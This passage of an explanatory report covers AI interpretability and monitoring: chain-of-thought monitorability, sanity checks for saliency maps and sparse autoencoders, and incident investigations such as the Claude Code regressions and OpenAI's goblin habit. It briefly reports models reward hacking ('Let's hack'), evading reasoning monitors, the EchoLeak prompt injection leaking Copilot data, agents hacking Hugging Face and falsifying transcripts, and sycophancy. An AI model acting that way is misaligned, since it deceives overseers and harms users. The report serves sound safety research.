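where H is the uncertainty about the output, in bits. If the prompt alone leaves "approve" and "refuse" equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes one of them 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits.

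The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, in one case because training had compressed it. The reward improved all three. It also helped models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. The full paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, distinguishes three ways reading the reasoning can fail: the information is missing, it is there but hard to understand, or the reader draws the wrong conclusion. The reward deals most directly with missing information. The paper leaves open whether the gains survive further training.

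### How strongly to penalise length

Written reasoning costs money and time, so developers have a reason to penalise long chains of thought. A simple version of such a reward is

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

With λ at 0.0001, cutting the reasoning from 2,000 tokens to 500 reduces the length penalty by 0.15. The cut raises the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than 15 percentage points. A model loses the least accuracy by dropping the steps it can do without writing them down, and those may include steps a reader needs. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty could have this effect.

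Longer reasoning is not necessarily more faithful, though. In Young's study, GPT-OSS-120B had a median of 951 reasoning tokens and a faithfulness rate of 84.9%, while OLMo-3-7B-Think had a median of 3,818 and a rate of 56.9%. These are different models, so we can't infer from this comparison how a penalty would affect either one. Bakker and Anwar's compressed model is more direct evidence that shortening can do damage and that later training can repair some of it. A developer who wants shorter reasoning should raise λ gradually and repeat the hint and editing tests at each step.

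### Reasoning in words or in hidden vectors

An ordinary transformer reduces its internal activity to one token before it starts on the next. The token carries little information, but people can read it. Some newer designs let the model continue its reasoning in hidden vectors, the lists of numbers inside the network. Some of these feed the final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Others, called recurrent-depth or looped transformers, send the activity through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Looping 32 layers four times allows up to 128 steps in a row, so the model could follow the 60-month debt without writing down any balances.

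Such a model may no longer need to put any of its reasoning into words. Researchers could still study the vectors with probes or sparse autoencoders, but without the text they would have to rely on these post-hoc tools despite their weaknesses. Korbak and colleagues suggest exploring hybrid designs that keep part of the reasoning visible. They also recommend that developers consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks readable reasoning, and document the decision if they deploy it.

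### The case for preserving it

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argue that readable reasoning offers a rare chance to oversee AI agents while other interpretability methods are not yet practical. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written so openly in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Reading the reasoning has also helped researchers discover that a test was faulty or that a model had recognised it as a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also concludes that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

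Written reasoning does not need to be complete to be useful for monitoring, because an automatic monitor that catches some failures is useful even if it misses others. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results and use them in training decisions, for instance by going back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes less readable.

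The paper raises several objections. Harmless-looking reasoning is not good evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without it, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. More capable models may also stop writing out what they don't need to. The most relevant objection for design is that a firm commitment to leave the reasoning alone could rule out better training. Rewarding sound steps might make a model safer even if its reasoning became somewhat less informative. Korbak and colleagues accept that this trade could be worth making, so they ask developers to weigh readability instead of asking for a ban. That position is sensible as long as developers measure how much readability is lost, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a reward has improved the reasoning or only its appearance.

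### How things stood in late 2026

Developers have begun to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets for testing this, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on the subject that includes an evaluation by AISI.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, reports that monitoring Astra's reasoning was substantially less effective than monitoring the earlier model Sol's. According to the commentary, OpenAI attributed the decline to growing capability and denied that Astra's recurrent depth or any direct pressure on the reasoning had caused it.

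Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported that some architectural changes do improve models' ability to reason without written steps. Both statements can be true, since the later one isn't specifically about Astra's design. The study also found that models are better at reasoning without written steps when the base model, before reasoning training, has a lower perplexity, which is a measure of how badly it predicts text. A model that typically gives the right next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lowering perplexity is the central aim of training a base model, so developers can hardly avoid this effect by leaving the reasoning alone.

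Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still treated the lack of such control as reassuring. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

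AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

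Time spent on competition mathematics does not translate directly into time spent on other work, but a loan officer rarely needs to think hard for 40 minutes about one application. A lender who uses such a model should assume that it can decide most cases without writing anything down, and should treat the reasoning it does write as leads to check.

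## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A lead from a model's written reasoning or any other explanation can sound right and still be wrong. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps of an image-recognition network with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a photograph. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the tracings, although an edge detector contains no information about the network. A map that outlines a bird is a plausible explanation of the answer "bird" because people recognise birds by their shape, but that does not show that the map is faithful to the network.

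### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues list five conditions that the explanations of an inherently interpretable model must meet:

- Nativeness: the parts that the explanation names belong to the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, before anyone makes a change, how far the change will move the output.
- Validity: the model met such changes in training, so its response to them reflects what it has learned.
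- Interpretation: the labels accurately describe what the named parts encode.
- Coverage: the named parts account for at least a chosen share of the output, and the explanation reports how much is left over.

An explanation can meet some of these conditions and fail others. In the earlier example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, the numbers are right but the label is incomplete. Replacing a word with zeros violates the validity condition if the training data contained no such blanks.

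Guide Labs wrote these conditions for Steerling-8B, whose design guarantees exact agreement for its concepts. Interpretation and coverage are harder to guarantee, so the company had to rely on measurements for them. The conditions are still a useful checklist for anyone else's explanations.

### A worked test

Suppose an explanation of a refused loan puts the contribution of the feature "unstable income" to the logit of "refuse" at 1.8. Removing the feature should then lower the logit by 1.8. An engineer ablates it, runs the model again and sees a drop of only 0.4. The agreement condition requires

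|observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

The difference here is 1.4, so with a tolerance of 0.3 the explanation fails. The error matters because, if the other logits stay the same, a drop of 1.8 would cut the odds of "refuse" to about a sixth of their former value, whereas a drop of 0.4 cuts them to about two-thirds.

The attribution method may have overestimated the feature's influence. Another part of the model may have compensated when the feature was removed, which researchers call the hydra effect. Or the ablation may have put the model into a state that never occurred in training, in which case the test was invalid and the explanation could still be right. The engineer can check for this last problem by setting the feature's activity to its average, or to its value from another application, instead of to zero.

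### The full procedure

A result for one applicant is weak evidence, so a proper test covers many inputs. It has five steps, one of which is to repeat the work with a different training seed, the number that sets the weights' random starting values.

| Step | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate what the explanation names | The named parts have no effect on the output | Other parts may matter as much |
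| Keep only what it names | The explanation omits something the output needs | A different set of parts may do equally well |
| Apply the method to a randomly initialised model | The method gives equally good results for a network that has learned nothing | This particular explanation may still be wrong |
| Repeat with another training seed | The explanation is an accident of one run | Both runs may produce the same mistake |
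| Check the labels on unseen cases | The label fits only the examples used to write it | The part may encode something else as well |

Keeping only the named parts is less conclusive than it looks, as the dispute over pruned circuits in sparse models showed.

The seed test repeats training with a different random seed, and an engineer can apply it to either the explanation tool or the model. If retraining a tool such as a sparse autoencoder on the same model produces different features, the old list was not the only way to describe the model. Madsen and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders do produce different features with different seeds. If retraining the model changes the explanation, the old explanation may still be true of the old model, but the lender can't assume that it will hold for next year's version.

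The unseen cases chosen to test a feature's label affect how strict the test is. A feature labelled "unstable income" should be active for a letter about seasonal work and inactive for one about a permanent job. It should also be inactive for a letter about unstable housing, which is a harder test than a random passage about football.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. With a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise give about 500 false findings.

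*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems. It cites studies in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues ran an early version of this check. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. The maps changed for plain gradients and for GradCAM, which highlights regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, gave the same maps however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients, the method Steerling-8B applies to words, had a mixed result. The outline of the bird in the test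 image remained visible, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original map.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training images' labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network had learned nothing general about the images, yet some methods still highlighted parts that looked sensible.

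Failing such a check does not always rule out a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed too when tested on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. A developer should therefore run the check on the data the product will use.

*The Dead Salmons* turns the check into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, scores each explanation, and computes

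p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe detects whether a film review is positive with 80% accuracy, and a probe does as well on 2 of 20 randomised copies of the model. Then p is 3/21, or 0.14, which is too high to rule out that a random network would give the same result. If a probe did as well on none of the copies, p would be 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are therefore enough for a basic test, and making them requires no retraining.

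The paper tried this on BERT, an older language model from Google. At every layer, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing. But the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed a trend towards a difference. Random layers pass on much of the information in the words themselves, so a probe can find sentiment in them that the model did not work out. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

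Some findings survive comparison with randomised models. Researchers had reported that language models represent where places are, because probes could recover latitude and longitude from place names. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, much of this information was already in the word representations, the numbers that stand for each word before the first layer. But the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than random layers placed on top of the same representations. Randomising the whole model tests whether training mattered at all, but testing whether the layers add anything requires keeping the word representations fixed.

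### When several explanations fit

Comparison with random networks cannot show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Suppose two neurons in a model, A and B, each detect a missed payment, and the model refuses the loan if either is active. *The Dead Salmons* analyses a network with this structure.

Ablating only neuron A or only neuron B changes nothing, because the other still causes the refusal. An engineer who ablates one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters. Keeping only A or only B reproduces every decision. This gives two equally short explanations that contradict each other, so an engineer can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

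The engineer can tell the explanations apart with a different intervention, which is to switch on each neuron separately for an applicant with no missed payments. The model refuses the applicant in both cases. An explanation that includes only A or only B fails to predict one of these refusals, so only the explanation with both neurons predicts every result.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence, along with the uncertainty. This is good advice for an engineer repairing the model, because fixing only A would leave B to cause the same refusal.

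### How reliable are sparse autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders have faced the most scrutiny of this kind. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained these autoencoders on the activity of transformers with random weights and up to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model labeled each feature, then used the label to identify text that activates the feature. In many settings, the labels worked about as well for random transformers as for trained ones.

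The usual scores did not capture how the features themselves differed, though. In random transformers, features at every depth typically responded to one or a few particular tokens, whereas in trained ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of features for more abstract ideas.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. One baseline fixed the features' directions at random values, and another fixed the patterns that activate them. In a softer version, the directions could move, but only within a limited distance of their random starting points. The best-known results compare these baselines with ordinary autoencoders on four standard measures:

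| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a label when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, researchers alter features so that the model places Paris in Japan, then check that it still gives French as the city's language.

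These results cast doubt on the measures, but they don't show that training an autoencoder achieves nothing. The softer baseline came closest to the trained autoencoders in reconstruction and editing, but its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. That leaves room for a good deal of learning in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles. The strictly frozen versions did worse, scoring about 0.6 on both reconstruction and editing, though that is still worryingly high for features whose directions or triggers are random.

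An experiment with artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues is more damaging to the case for autoencoders. They generated activity from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could find them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common directions. If the same happens with real models, autoencoders may miss the features an engineer needs to find the cause of a rare failure.

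### Why some researchers still use them

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and leave open whether the tool itself is sound. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers responded similarly to the work on random transformers, accepting the results but attributing them partly to the automatic labelling.

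Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend sparse autoencoders more fully. They agree that the tool is often a poor choice when someone already knows which concept to look for. In a study of 113 classification tasks, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activity did at least as well as those using sparse autoencoders. In another study, just asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after such results.

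But a classifier needs a concept to start from. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts, which is useful for open questions such as what makes people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues cite work that found predictive concepts this way, including some that predicted a congressional speaker's party. A researcher can then test each candidate without the autoencoder, for instance by labelling new headlines and counting clicks.

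This is a good defence of the tool as a source of hypotheses, and *The Dead Salmons* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands. The argument does not support treating a feature as an established part of the model's reasoning. Anthropic, which helped make the method popular, called it a valuable tool in its *Circuits Updates* (2026). In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company wrote that such tools had taught it a great deal but their outputs still need interpretation.

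### Can a reader predict what the model will do?

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be useless to a person. A list of 3,000 features with the exact contribution of each would predict the effect of any ablation, but a loan officer could not use it. *The Dead Salmons* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only models with a few interacting parts.

Simulation tests measure whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase version. A loan officer sees an application, the model's decision, and an altered application with, say, €2,000 less debt. The officer predicts the model's decision on the altered application, then predicts again after reading an explanation of the original decision.

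benefit = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The comparison is necessary because an officer may do well without any explanation. If the model gives the same decision on 80% of the altered applications, an officer who always repeats the original decision will be right 80% of the time.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations written by GPT-4 raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale.

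The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes they misled participants. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to infer that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's answer.

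Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as the readers instead, though the results can be very different. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The AI judge agreed with the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, so its gains are a poor guide to how much a person would benefit.

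An AI reader may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict another model's classifications, such as the profession described in a short biography. On several datasets, they scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They seemed to be solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the other model. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

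One remedy is to replace class names such as "surgeon" with "Class 0", so that the reader has to learn from the explanations what each class means. But then an explanation can score well just by revealing the hidden name. Poché and colleagues showed this with a dummy method that explained each class only by giving its real name. The dummy scored higher than every genuine method they tested.

Evidence on whether models' own explanations help AI readers is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they did. Its tests covered seven domains and included some of the most capable models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models trained to explain their own unusual behaviour. Their explanations helped weak AI readers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations often included confident, specific but wrong claims about what would have changed the answer.

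An explanation can score well on a simulation test, in which people use it to predict the model's decisions, without being faithful. Suppose the model refuses applicants because of their debts, but the explanation gives missed payments as the reason. The two usually go together, so a loan officer who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. The test should include applicants with large debts and no missed payments, and others with small debts and missed payments. It should also include plenty of cases that the model gets wrong, as Poché and colleagues recommend, because an officer who knows the right decision can predict the cases the model gets right without understanding the model.

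## Finding the cause of a failure under time pressure

Testing an explanation thoroughly requires many inputs, randomised copies of the model and sometimes retraining. A company whose live system has started giving wrong answers has to act before it can finish such a test.

### The order of work

Suppose a lender's refusals jump from 20% to 35% of applications one morning. The first priority is to limit the harm. Without knowing the cause, the lender can return to last week's version of the model or send every refusal to a loan officer. Before making either change, the engineer should save the affected applications, the model's outputs, and the exact version and settings, because a rollback can destroy this evidence.

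Next, the engineer has to reproduce the fault outside the live system. An additive model always gives the same application the same score, so one rerun is enough. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so a fault may appear in only some runs. If it appears in 5% of runs, 30 reruns will miss it about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). The engineer needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

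An engineer can locate the fault by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the fault disappears. The possible causes, roughly from quickest to slowest to test, are the software around the model, the prompt, the data, the reward used in training, and the weights. Restoring an old version of the software may take minutes, while retraining with a different reward may take weeks.

If the company has made 64 changes since the last good version, the engineer can undo half of them, see whether the fault persists, and repeat with the half that contains the cause. Six rounds are enough to find a single faulty change. The search can fail when several changes cause the fault together. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that changes that had each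 looked beneficial may have caused the problem together.

The last step is to explain the fault. The engineer can roll back Monday's software update once they know the refusals began with it, but the lender also has to find the other applicants the fault affected. A good explanation leads to a prediction the engineer can check. For example, if the update records missing addresses as zero months of residence, applicants with a complete address history should have had normal decisions.

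An explanation can also show how serious an incident is. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) imagines a company that catches its model putting a security hole into important monitoring code. The model might be confused or dangerous, and Nanda expects no proper response unless someone can make a rigorous case for what happened and why.

### What has to exist beforehand

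After an incident, investigators can't recreate most of the evidence they need. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents with AI agents into three groups and list the records that help identify each. System factors are choices by the developer, such as the training data or the system prompt (the standing instruction sent with every request). Contextual factors come from the task and the environment. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking a file, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

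| Record | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| System prompts, change logs, logs of the surrounding software | System factors |
| Users' prompts, retrieved web pages, the state and errors of tools | Contextual factors |
| Written reasoning, outputs and actions, timestamps | All three groups |
| Model version, random seed, settings | Mainly needed to reproduce the incident |

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why these records are needed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the surrounding software had failed to filter the email. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised that they did not come from the user and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might have helped to settle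 this, though such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

Complete logs contain private information and cost money to store. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping them for a limited period and extending it when an incident needs investigation or when the agent does risky work, such as handling purchases. At the time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but it had agreed with some business customers to keep nothing. It may be impossible to fully investigate a fault that such a customer reports.

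Even a large collection of records can have gaps. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and 1.2 million message-board entries, but the transcripts lacked timestamps for individual actions, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them.

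Outside investigators also need access to people and models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants them to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. For the most thorough investigations, METR would add experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

Readable parts of a model can shorten the search for a cause if someone records their values during normal operation. Suppose the lender uses an additive model. Last week, "months at current address" added 0.2 on average to the log-odds of repayment. This week it subtracts 0.7, while the other terms have hardly moved. The engineer knows within minutes to check the address column. Engineers can compare the scores in a concept bottleneck in the same way.

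Ordinary language models have no such terms. A sparse autoencoder is a partial substitute, but someone has to train it before the emergency and may have to retrain it when the model changes. Tracing a circuit is even less practical, because each simple circuit in OpenAI's small sparse models took about a researcher-day to trace.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code, its programming agent, had gotten worse. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026).

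Anthropic quickly established that its API, through which other software uses the same models, was unaffected. The fault therefore had to lie in the products built around the models. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Period in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
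| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The lower effort and the faulty deletion overlapped for twelve days, and the instruction to write less came after Anthropic had reversed both. Each change also affected a different share of the traffic, so users saw a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early reports from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty in August 2025, when three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse.

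Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, but the company restored high effort when enough users said they preferred better answers.

Claude Code did have a bug that deleted the model's reasoning. The program normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic stores recent conversations in a cache, which makes them cheaper to continue. After an hour without activity, the cached copy was gone anyway, so the company decided to save money by clearing the old reasoning once when the user returned. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept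 only the latest block. If a user sent a message while the model was working on a task, even the reasoning for that task disappeared.

The model kept working with less and less of a record of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, because the altered conversations no longer matched the cache.

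Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by the company's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. InfoQ (2026) noted that staff were also mostly using different builds from the public. A log of exactly what the model received on each turn would have been more direct evidence than the screen.

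Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. The company already knew the code was faulty, so this test doesn't measure how many false alarms such reviews would raise.

The instruction to write less limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ablated the system prompt rather than the model, removing its lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

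A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 70% to 67%. With 200 independent tasks per run, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two runs by about 4.6 percentage points, which is more than the drop. With 4,000 tasks per run, the typical shift is about 1 point, and the drop is much easier to detect. Anthropic has since promised to test every system prompt change more broadly, release changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version.

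### What one user's logs could show

Before Anthropic published its findings, a heavy user tried to diagnose the decline from outside. The audit, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. InfoQ credits it to Stella Laurenzo, but according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Laurenzo filed the complaint on GitHub and Ben Vanik analysed the data. Claude wrote the audit's text from the logs.

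The number of files the agent read for each file it edited fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Edits to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7% of all edits. benvanik attributed the decline to reduced reasoning and noted that it became public on 8 March, when Claude Code was hiding more than half of the model's reasoning from users.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. The hidden text was also missing from the logs on the user's computer, so Claude may have concluded from them that the model had not reasoned.

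This reply doesn't account for everything in the audit. According to the logs, the median length of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, when all of it was still visible. Cherny pointed to two deliberate changes: a setting introduced on 9 February that lets the model decide how long to reason, and the lower default effort in March. Only the February change came early enough to explain that drop.

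The dates also don't fit Anthropic's three changes very well. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the changes. The audit could hardly have detected the bug that deleted reasoning, because the data end six days after it went live.

Changes in how the user worked may explain part of the decline. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. Most of the January logs were lost, which left only two weeks as a baseline. Within that baseline, the weekly figure fell from 21.8 to 6.3, a steeper drop than the one the audit reports as a regression. The logs are good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but weak evidence of why. To separate the possible causes, someone would have had to rerun the same tasks with the old and new settings.

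### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In another case, training caused the fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in tone. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked it to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

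The habit became much stronger with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI split the traffic by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3%. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common under Nerdy:

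(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The system prompt explained some of this, but the habit was growing from model to model, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used its programming agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The reward applied only to training examples with the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked both kinds of example during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The habit probably spread through a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them. Some of the model's answers then became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit even without the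 prompt.

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. Its training examples contained many references to goblins and gremlins, and a surplus of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without one. OpenAI had to rely on an instruction in Codex's prompt, which limited these mentions without changing the model's weights.

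The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, which confirms that they were concentrated in that personality. The comparison of rewards gives a plausible reason for them. The most direct test would be to train the same model without that reward, but OpenAI's account includes no such result.

Splitting the traffic by setting took little effort and gave the investigation its first real lead. A company can do the same at the first complaint if it records the setting with each response. Even a harmless habit is worth this effort, because the next model can learn it from the current model's answers.

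### Attributing a fault to a feature

In both cases, the investigators started from something outside the model, such as a product's version or a user's setting. Without such a lead, investigators can look for a cause in the model's internal activity. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method OpenAI developed for this. "Latent" is another word for a feature.

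The method compares two answers that a model gave to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. For each answer, it estimates how much less likely the answer would have been if a feature had stayed at its average strength. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so L rises when a feature that promoted the answer is held at its average. Measuring this effect exactly requires running the model again for each feature, but the team typically uses autoencoders with about 2 million features, so this would take too much computation.

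Instead, the method estimates the change from the slope of the loss:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activity at one token of the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how fast the loss changes as the activity changes. One calculation of g is enough for all 2 million features.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 and an average of 1, and the slope for the bad answer is −0.2. Then δ is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.8 and cut the bad answer's probability to about 45% of its former value. For the acceptable answer, the slope is +0.05, so δ is −0.2. The two values of δ differ by 1.0, which makes the feature a strong candidate for the cause. A feature for medicine might raise the probability of both answers equally, in which case the difference would be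 zero.

The researchers average these differences over all the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers. The estimate is poor if the slope changes much between the feature's actual strength and its average. They therefore test the 100 highest-scoring features by steering. They strengthen or suppress each one, let the model write new answers, and have GPT-5 grade them.

The team tried this on two faults. The first fault was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. The model had learned to give inaccurate health information and then became harmful more broadly. The team used 35 pairs of its answers. The second fault was that a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and for this the team used 148 pairs.

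The same feature ranked first for both faults. It made words such as "outrage" and "screaming" more likely and was most active in heated political writing, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% in one test and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. No other feature they tested had as large an effect on either.

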